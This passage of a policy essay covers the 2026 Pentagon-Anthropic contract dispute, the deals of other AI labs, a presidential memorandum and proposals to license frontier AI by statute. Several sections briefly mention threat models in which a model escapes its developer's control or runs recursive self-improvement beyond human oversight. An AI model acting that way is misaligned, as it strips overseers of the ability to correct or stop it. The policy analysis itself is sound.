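Hegseth turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 9 January 2026. He issued three memorandums that day, including one on AI strategy, and followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's preferred name for the Pentagon, he treated military AI as a race. He wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect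 alignment". Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend.

In the passage that mattered to Anthropic, near the end of the order, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The passage came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He gave the acquisition office 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, whether for a targeting system or a chatbot that answers questions about pay.

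The phrase does set a limit, but it doesn't specify who interprets the law. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first. A supplier that disagreed with their reading would have no clause of its own to cite, and on a classified network it would rarely learn what they had decided.

Hegseth also ordered program managers to build AI systems from parts that outsiders can replace without the main contractor's help. That would protect the military fairly well against a difficult supplier, even if every supplier kept its usage policy. But such systems take time to build, and by January the talks with Anthropic were already going badly.

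### From autumn to the deadline

The talks began in autumn 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language on those two limits.

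Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments in an essay in January. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro added to the tension. The military had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, and Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned this when talking to a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced the standoff partly to "extreme hypotheticals and games of telephone".

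The Pentagon had another reason to hold firm. It was also trying to bring OpenAI, Google and xAI onto its classified networks, and those companies would have started by asking for any concession Anthropic had won. One source conceded that the dispute helped by showing the three companies what to expect, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

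Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. He then gave Anthropic until late afternoon on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency.

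As an alternative, Hegseth said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, the statute Biden had used for his reporting rule, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two limits. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable. They are easier to reconcile if the danger was dependence, because an army that can't do without a product is most vulnerable to the seller's conditions. But a government that expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying it. An order under the act could have removed the weapons clause, but it wouldn't have made Claude any better at distinguishing combatants from civilians. Officials later dropped the idea of using the act.

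Two days after the meeting, Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The company said the new draft contained "legalese" that would let officials ignore the safeguards at will. That night Michael accused Amodei on social media of lying and of wanting to control the military personally.

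Even so, the two sides nearly agreed. On Friday morning, according to The Decoder's summary of an Atlantic account, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team would remove phrases such as "as appropriate" from the Pentagon's commitments. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* (Frenkel, Metz and Barnes), based on interviews with a dozen people who knew about the talks, reports that later that day only a few words about the surveillance of Americans remained unsettled. Michael wanted to collect and analyse unclassified bulk data from commercial sellers, such as phone locations and browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the statute on national security wiretaps. In return, it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data.

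At 3:47 p.m. Trump posted an order for every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He had told Hegseth that morning that the post was ready. The negotiators kept talking. Michael asked for Amodei and was told that he was in a meeting and needed more time, but Michael did not give him more time. At 5:14 p.m., 13 minutes after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which Anthropic fought in court for the rest of the year.

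Frenkel and her colleagues put the failure down largely to frustration between men who disliked each other, and a message from Michael gives this some support. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But a substantive disagreement remained over bulk data. Amodei wrote in a memo that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to Dataconomy. Michael gave a similar account on a podcast quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, saying that Anthropic had not wanted the Pentagon to "bulk collect public information on people" with its model. The talks therefore broke down over the use of commercially available data, although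 the public argument was mostly about autonomous weapons.

### What the other companies accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to the Pentagon's request to allow "all lawful use" of its model Grok on classified systems. Axios reported the signed deal on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. xAI did not respond to requests for comment and has said little about any limits of its own. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would manage the risks, and pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared on Google.

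OpenAI was the most open about its terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Michael the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and they had a rough framework within a day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract and lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract still allows "all lawful purposes". To enforce its red lines, OpenAI relies mostly on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can use the model only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the filters around it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI could also end the contract if officials broke the terms.

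The weapons clause on its own is weaker than the red line. It forbids the Pentagon to let the model "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Shoker thinks the word "direct" narrows the clause further, because a model could be part of an autonomous weapon without making the final decision. OpenAI maintains that later changes in the rules won't matter, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published text gives the weapons directive's date in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions Pentagon policy without a date, and a government lawyer could reasonably read that as whatever policy is in force at the time.

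OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. Anthropic considered the same solution during its talks and rejected it because drones can connect to distant data centres and the Pentagon is working to move computing power closer to the fighting. A model running in Virginia can therefore still choose a target elsewhere. This seems right about where military networks are heading, although a connection that an enemy can jam is a poor basis for a weapon with no human operator.

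OpenAI also ended up with more practical power over the Pentagon than Anthropic had. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to respect its limits, and could not monitor whether it did. OpenAI claims that it can check independently whether anyone crosses its lines, and its filters can presumably block a request as it comes in. That makes OpenAI better able to interfere in the middle of an operation, which may have been the Pentagon's main concern about a supplier. Altman presented the difference as one of principle, saying that OpenAI wanted to design a safe system but did not want a say in specific lawful military actions. That distinction would matter little to a commander whose request was blocked.

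Google followed on 27 April. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Google would provide its commercial models through a programming interface, on "industry-standard practices and terms". The spokesperson also said the company remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". A Pentagon official confirmed that the agreement includes the lawful-use language.

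Most of what is known about Google's wording comes from the technology publication The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify. It reported that Google had proposed language on surveillance and weapons during the talks. Under the final text, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the system is "not intended for" such uses without human oversight and "should not" be used for them. The text also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept control of its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dismissed the restrictions as "aspirational language". More than 600 Google employees had asked the company to refuse all classified work,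 arguing that it could not know about harmful uses or stop them.

### An example: bought data about Americans

Suppose an Army counterintelligence office buys a year of location records for a million phones in an American port city. The records list device numbers but no names. An analyst can soon identify a phone's owner from the house where it is kept at night and the workplace where it is kept during the day, but might manage only a few dozen phones a week by hand. With a frontier model, the office could go through the records for all million phones and add browsing histories and card payments bought from other sellers.

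The office might want to use this in two ways. It could ask the model to profile every resident, listing each person's home, employer, church, doctor and friends, and rank them by how suspicious they look. Or it could look for a single phone belonging to a suspected foreign agent who is not an American, which would also mean searching everyone else's records. The contracts would treat these requests roughly as follows.

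| Terms | Profile every resident | Find one foreign agent's phone |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful use", which xAI accepted | Allowed if the Pentagon considers it lawful | Allowed if the Pentagon considers it lawful |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably allowed, with some restriction on the search | Allowed |
| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Google, as reported | Discouraged, but Google could not stop it | Allowed |
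| Anthropic's last request | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under "all lawful use," the result depends on surveillance law, which lets officials buy the records without a warrant. The profiles might violate other rules, such as the Constitution's protections for religion and protest or the Pentagon's internal rules on intelligence about Americans. But the office and its own lawyers would decide whether the profiles broke those rules.

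OpenAI's first version barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". An office that limited its search to one city and one year could argue that the monitoring was constrained. It could also argue that openly sold records are not private. Michael's phrase "public information" suggests that the Pentagon might have taken that view.

After heavy criticism, OpenAI negotiated an addition that made the terms much tighter. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and expressly covers the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal information. Profiling the port city would clearly break this rule, but the hunt for the foreign agent probably would not, because the office would not be deliberately tracking the Americans in the data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate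 agreement to use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) still found OpenAI's public explanations muddled, and outsiders can't check how the Pentagon interprets "deliberate".

Google's reported terms are the closest to a statement of hopes. It is unclear whether their condition about appropriate human oversight applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, the office "should not" build the profiles without such oversight, but having an officer review the results might be enough. If Google objected anyway, the Pentagon could cite the clause that denies the company a veto.

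Anthropic's final request was the broadest, and the one the Pentagon had the most reason to object to. A ban on using Claude with commercial bulk data about Americans would have prevented the profiles, but it would also have kept the office from using Claude to search that data for a spy, which most Americans would presumably support. Amodei had said that he backed lawful counterintelligence, and the office could still have pursued the agent with intercepted communications. But it would have had to give up the commercial data, a useful source, or analyze it with another company's model.

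But the OpenAI amendment makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon was defending a fixed principle. Three days after it refused Anthropic a promise about commercially bought data, it gave one to OpenAI. If the Pentagon conceded nothing by doing so, because it already regards domestic surveillance as illegal, it could have offered Anthropic the same words. The qualifier "deliberate", the public criticism of OpenAI's first version and Michael's preference for dealing with Altman may each partly explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently.

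### The June memorandum

On 5 June, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The memorandum replaced one Biden issued in October 2024 and contains four instructions that affect suppliers.

- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
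- They must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes companies that work as subcontractors.
- Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one personally to two White House advisers within 30 days.
- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly take on the best models from several suppliers at once.

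The memorandum does not contain the words "any lawful use". Its first instruction is about who controls a system, not what the system is for. Claude, as the Pentagon ran it, already met this requirement, because Anthropic could not disable or alter a deployed copy, and a new version reached military systems only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested it. OpenAI's arrangement fits the requirement less clearly, because the company updates its filters at its own discretion, though the Pentagon may treat the filters as part of the product it approved. Many people took the memorandum as an answer to Anthropic, and an agency could also read "prevent use of" to cover a clause in a usage policy. Any supplier that insists on limits would then risk losing its contracts.

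Trump's rule on surveillance bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This does not change the port city's situation, because the office's purchase is lawful and its commander can authorise the analysis. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused the White House of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

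Trump told Defense Secretary Hegseth to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. This weakens the argument that the law already sets the limits, because the directive is the main written rule on human judgment in American weapons and Hegseth can rewrite it without asking Congress. If a contract permits every lawful use, or requires human control only where Pentagon policy does, the Pentagon can change some of the limits on its own use of the model.

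*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of this problem by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admitted, and he approved of making commanders responsible for how they use AI. He doubted that people would trust this administration to follow its own text, and asked how the country gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum settled who controls a deployed system but not who decides what counts as lawful. He would give that decision to Congress rather than to the laboratory, the executive branch or the courts.

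In April, Axios judged Congress far from passing any safeguards for military AI, though advocates hoped to add some to the annual defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" to give the human operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think. Nguyen wanted lawmakers to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into statute. To restrict the use of bought data, they would also have to change what is lawful. If Congress required a warrant before officials could buy the port city's records, the "any lawful use" standard would rule out the profiles too. Had that requirement already been law, the Pentagon and Anthropic would have had much less to disagree about.

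## The case for less intervention and the case for licensing by law

Congress has never decided who may stop an AI model from reaching the public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI held back one of its own at the government's request. Critics who agree on little else objected to settling such cases one company at a time. Some, including the investor David Sacks and the James Madison Institute, want officials to do less, keeping testing voluntary and leaving the release decision to the developer. Others accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release, but they want Congress to write down when it may do so, by what standard, and how a company can appeal. The strongest version of this would be a licensing regime, in which no developer could release a frontier model without permission.

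### The argument for keeping tests voluntary

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, put the case for the James Madison Institute in May, when the White House was reportedly considering a review of models before public release. Combined with the objections Sacks has made, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Review delays American models while foreign competitors keep releasing theirs.
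2. The costs of complying are mostly fixed, so large companies can bear them and small ones can't.
3. A company that earns nothing from a model until officials approve it will give them what they ask for, including changes to what the model says.
4. Powers of this kind grow, and the next administration inherits them.
5. Voluntary testing finds the same dangers without giving officials that power.

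The delays of 2026 were short. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to release GPT-5.6 generally, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks. But an established approval system can be much slower, as it is for medicines. A company has usually spent years on human trials before it applies for approval of an ordinary new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, by which time a frontier model could be obsolete.

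Drug companies tolerate the wait for approval because patents protect them from copies for years, and because foreign competitors need the same approval before they can sell to American pharmacies. AI developers have neither protection. A competitor can release a similar model a month later, and Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model without US government approval. A long review would therefore probably do more commercial damage in AI than in medicine. This is a good argument against a ten-month review, but a much weaker one against the 30 days in Trump's June order.

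The third premise is the most worrying. Loesel imagines officials asking for safeguards against cyberattacks, and their successors asking a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Medicines and aircraft are little help in judging this risk, since they don't express political views. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to write rules for frontier models, has the same fear about the present system. It says officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Both warnings are hypothetical, and neither source cites a case in which officials used their power this way.

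Loesel supports the fourth premise with the example of China. In 2022 the Chinese government began to require internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public chatbots. Regulators then withheld approval until a model reflected "core socialist values", so the registry became a licence. This is a fair warning about registries, but it is less convincing as an example of good intentions leading to bad results, because the 2023 rules already told developers to uphold those values. Control over speech was part of the plan. An American developer could also challenge such a demand in an independent court.

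Loesel proposes relying instead on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. He adopts a suggestion by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This needs no new law, and the main companies already take part.

Voluntary testing runs into difficulty when CAISI finds something alarming and the developer disagrees. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the same problem about the June order, which has no provision for disputes still open after 30 days. A voluntary tester can only report its findings. Officials frightened by the report will look for some other power to use, and a developer who expects this is not really free to ignore them. Less intervention would therefore also require a law, because Congress would have to limit the Commerce Department's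 existing powers to make testing truly voluntary.

### The argument for a statute

Supporters of legislation think some models may be dangerous enough for the government to stop. The Center for American Progress thinks another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that the action may have been legitimate. It objects to how officials acted.

The executive branch already has power over frontier AI but no rules for using it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the legal authority for the June order plausible, though the facts were unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that Washington can do a great deal to control frontier AI on national security grounds, but that no coherent body of law tells it when to act or what standard to apply. His criticism would hold even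 if Commerce acted lawfully, because a court ruling that upheld the order would confirm how few limits the law contains.

Without a standard, a developer cannot know how to comply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company must do to get a licence. Publishing the August framework might have helped, but officials kept it private. In October, Adam Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it kept developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, American developers can lose a flagship product with little warning.

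The last premise is that only Congress can repair this. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how courts might treat AI licensing, concludes that agencies would need new legislation before they could license models. The premise is true of a formal licensing regime and partly true of the other repairs. The administration could immediately publish its standards and let companies appeal to a panel of officials without anyone's approval, but a later president could withdraw both just as quickly.

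The proposals differ in how much power they would grant. The Center for American Progress might give the president a temporary power, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would apply whichever legal authority the president used. This matters because if a law created a careful new process but left export controls alone, officials could use those controls to bypass it.

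The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge, and says Congress could also fund an independent authority to test models and possibly license them. It is at least as worried about staff as about legal powers. The administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the three agencies behind the June order's tests, and has proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls for a new review agency with proportionate remedies, so that officials have milder options than an emergency export ban.

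### Amodei's three versions

Amodei has asked for more specific rules than any of these groups. In June 2026 he argued that Trump's order should go further and make testing mandatory, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic then turned its June framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft in October. Amodei published a third set of proposals on 30 November.

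| | When the government could block a model | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June framework | If releasing it posed a catastrophic risk | Congress could override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework |
| Draft bill, leaked in October | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Congress would override some of them |
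| November essay | Before training or before release | States could go further in most areas |

The draft bill restricted the risks it covered by cause as well as by amount of harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would look for these risks and report any imminent one within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

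The draft made safety advocates furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. That would be true if the draft's narrow test replaced the broad discretion officials have now, since Commerce probably could not have shown an imminent billion-dollar loss from Fable 5 in June. But critics of the June suspension had been asking for a narrow, written test. Any law that protects developers from arbitrary orders will sometimes protect a developer whose model is dangerous, and lawmakers have to decide how often to accept that.

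Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. He wrote that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft.

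The November proposals were much stronger. In the essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
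- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
- The government would help set the overall pace at the frontier.

As a speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The wait is meant to give people time to study each generation before it changes the next. Amodei would also let the government block training or release. The waiting period goes beyond anything in Trump's June order because it restricts what a company does with a model on its own computers.

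Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait, but only for 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from AI that nobody can control. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, leaving much more time to notice a problem. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the older models while they waited.

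### Regulatory capture

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that such rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

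His argument has some support in medicine. The application fee for a new drug is more than $4 million, and late-stage trials cost far more, so small biotechnology companies often sell their discoveries to large ones. Congress lets the FDA waive the fee for a small company's first application, but the company must still pay for the trials. The comparison is weaker for frontier AI because a frontier developer has already spent enormous sums on training. Testing adds fairly little to that, whereas it makes up most of the cost of developing many drugs.

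Anthropic's June framework also exempted small companies. According to Quartz (2026), it covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A start-up that adapts a model for dentists would be well outside it. If Congress kept those thresholds, Sacks's point about small custom models would mostly no longer apply.

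The exemption leaves out smaller models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these too, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that covered them would be safer, but it would also impose the costs that Sacks predicts.

Writers who favour regulation make their own version of the charge. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition for profit makes the risks worse. But he does not think Amodei should decide the pace, because Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI have not designed. The October draft gives this complaint some support, though it suggests the opposite problem from the one Sacks describes. Sacks fears rules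 so heavy that only giant companies can afford them, while Hashim thought the draft's rules were light enough to suit Anthropic's business.

Amodei acknowledged in September that his advocacy had brought accusations of regulatory capture. The best reply in his November essay is that a federal law should mostly set a minimum. States could go further, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Amodei's company, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite, as much of the industry did in 2025 when it sought to override state laws.

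Regulatory capture is also possible without a law. Just Security points out that Trump's June order directs the government to design its voluntary framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The order contains no criteria for choosing a trusted partner, and the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances. A large company with a Washington office can do that more easily than a small one. Just Security concludes that the biggest developers may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from comprehensive regulation.

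### Aircraft, reactors and films

A licensing law needs something to measure, and aviation has a mature system for doing this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing copies of it. AI licensing would not need the second certificate because copies of a model are exact. The design certificate would be harder to adapt. FAA engineers can check a design against rules that draw on decades of crash investigations, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. A developer can also change its model's safeguards overnight, so a certificate could soon stop matching the model in use.

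Mark and Scher note that Congress created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They think waiting for an equivalent AI disaster could be fatal, since people might not recover control of a system more capable than they are. If Mark and Scher are right, lawmakers have to write the rules before they have disasters to learn from, and should expect to get some of the rules wrong.

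Aviation also shows why it matters who does the checking. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Anthropic's draft would have relied on evaluators whom developers could pay. An approval system can still work when companies fund the testing. Drug makers pay for their own trials, but FDA staff examine the data and make the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a different framework from June, noted that there are only about five frontier laboratories. With so few laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

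The framework the institute reviewed would have made CAISI's evaluation compulsory but given CAISI no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This rule avoids the indefinite waits that Sacks's side fears, but it means an understaffed office could let every model through by missing its deadlines.

Amodei's proposals on training are closer to the regulation of nuclear power. A company traditionally needs one permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor and another licence to run it, so officials decide before the reactor exists. The comparison fails because a reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, while a company can start a training run, or put a new model to work on its successor, inside an existing data centre. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether a company had waited 60 days, so enforcing the speed limit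 would depend on the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

Models also differ from aircraft and reactors in that publishing one may count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that the requirement restricted his expression, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would allow a properly designed licensing system either way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build speech protections into any licensing law regardless.

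In 1965, when some states still licensed films, the Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*. It held that the censor had to prove the case for a ban, act within a short fixed period, and get a prompt court decision. A model licence on those terms would give developers most of what they lacked in June. It would also require officials to move quickly, but Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary agency procedure can keep up with AI. Federal rulemaking, with its notice and comment periods, often takes more than a year.

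### What the two sides share

Both groups of critics reacted similarly to the June suspension. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called it a failure to adhere to the rule of law. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, from the newsletter Out of Control, opposes licensing on the FDA model and expresses suspicion that Anthropic wants it. But it also calls for a "balanced statutory framework" with clear standards and transparent procedures, under civilian authorities, which resembles the Center for American Progress's position.

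Both sides also object to favouritism. The Brennan Center notes that some developers donated sizable sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions. Published criteria that applied to every company, whether for a voluntary test or a licence, would make such gifts less useful. A good benchmark would also help both sides. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the June order, though it disclaimed licensing, started to build the measuring instrument that a mandatory regime would need.

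The two sides disagree about whether anyone should have the power to block a model. Loesel thinks that power will eventually do more harm than the models it stops would, because some future administration will abuse it. Supporters of a statute answer that the power already exists and that the events of June proved it. If they are right, the executive will have more discretion if Congress does nothing than it would under a licensing law. Loesel's side could answer this argument by asking Congress to take the existing power away, but it would then have to defend leaving the government unable to stop a model that its own testers thought dangerous.

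### Congress after the November elections

Lawmakers had introduced at least two relevant bills by late summer, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress describes both as early attempts to address the problem. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger than Anthropic's draft. Amodei has also endorsed three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He hopes they would slow China enough for American companies to be more careful.

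None of these had become law by December. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress mostly followed him. States and foreign governments have gone ahead with their own laws and bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares these and finds that a few requirements recur, such as a written safety plan, its publication, and an assessment of the model's risks. Congress could adopt these requirements fairly easily, though none of them lets an official stop a release. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that state action is not enough for a technology so central to national security and foreign relations.

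Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, but it will still need Trump's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto, and the White House may oppose it. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals were also poorly received outside his own company. OpenAI's position is closer to his than that suggests. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

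Control of the committees will matter sooner than any bill. The majority party decides which hearings to hold and can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. The Center for American Progress has already asked for hearings on the June suspension and the delay to GPT-5.6, and suggested that the next Congress hold them if this one does not. A committee could also demand the unpublished August framework, so that lawmakers would know what rules they were being asked to replace.

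## The case for national control of the models a country relies on

Many governments outside the United States worry more about who controls a model than about what it might do. A foreign power could order the developer to switch the model off, demand the data that officials type into it, or influence how it answers questions about a disputed border.

These risks need different remedies. A ministry that uses a closed model on the developer's servers is exposed to all of them. Hosting the model on servers at home makes the data harder for foreigners to reach, but the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting on French soil would not stop Washington from shutting off an American service. If the ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, nobody abroad can disable that copy or read the prompts, though the developer's choices in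 training still shape the answers. Training a model at home removes that foreign influence too, but gives the home government an opportunity to shape the answers itself.

Governments have responded mainly by keeping foreign models off official computers, requiring approval before a model reaches the public, or funding domestic models. Until June 2026, the usual example of a risky foreign supplier was Chinese.

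### How allies reacted in June

The American export controls of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. British hospitals, banks and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the ban covered cyber defenders working for America's international partners.

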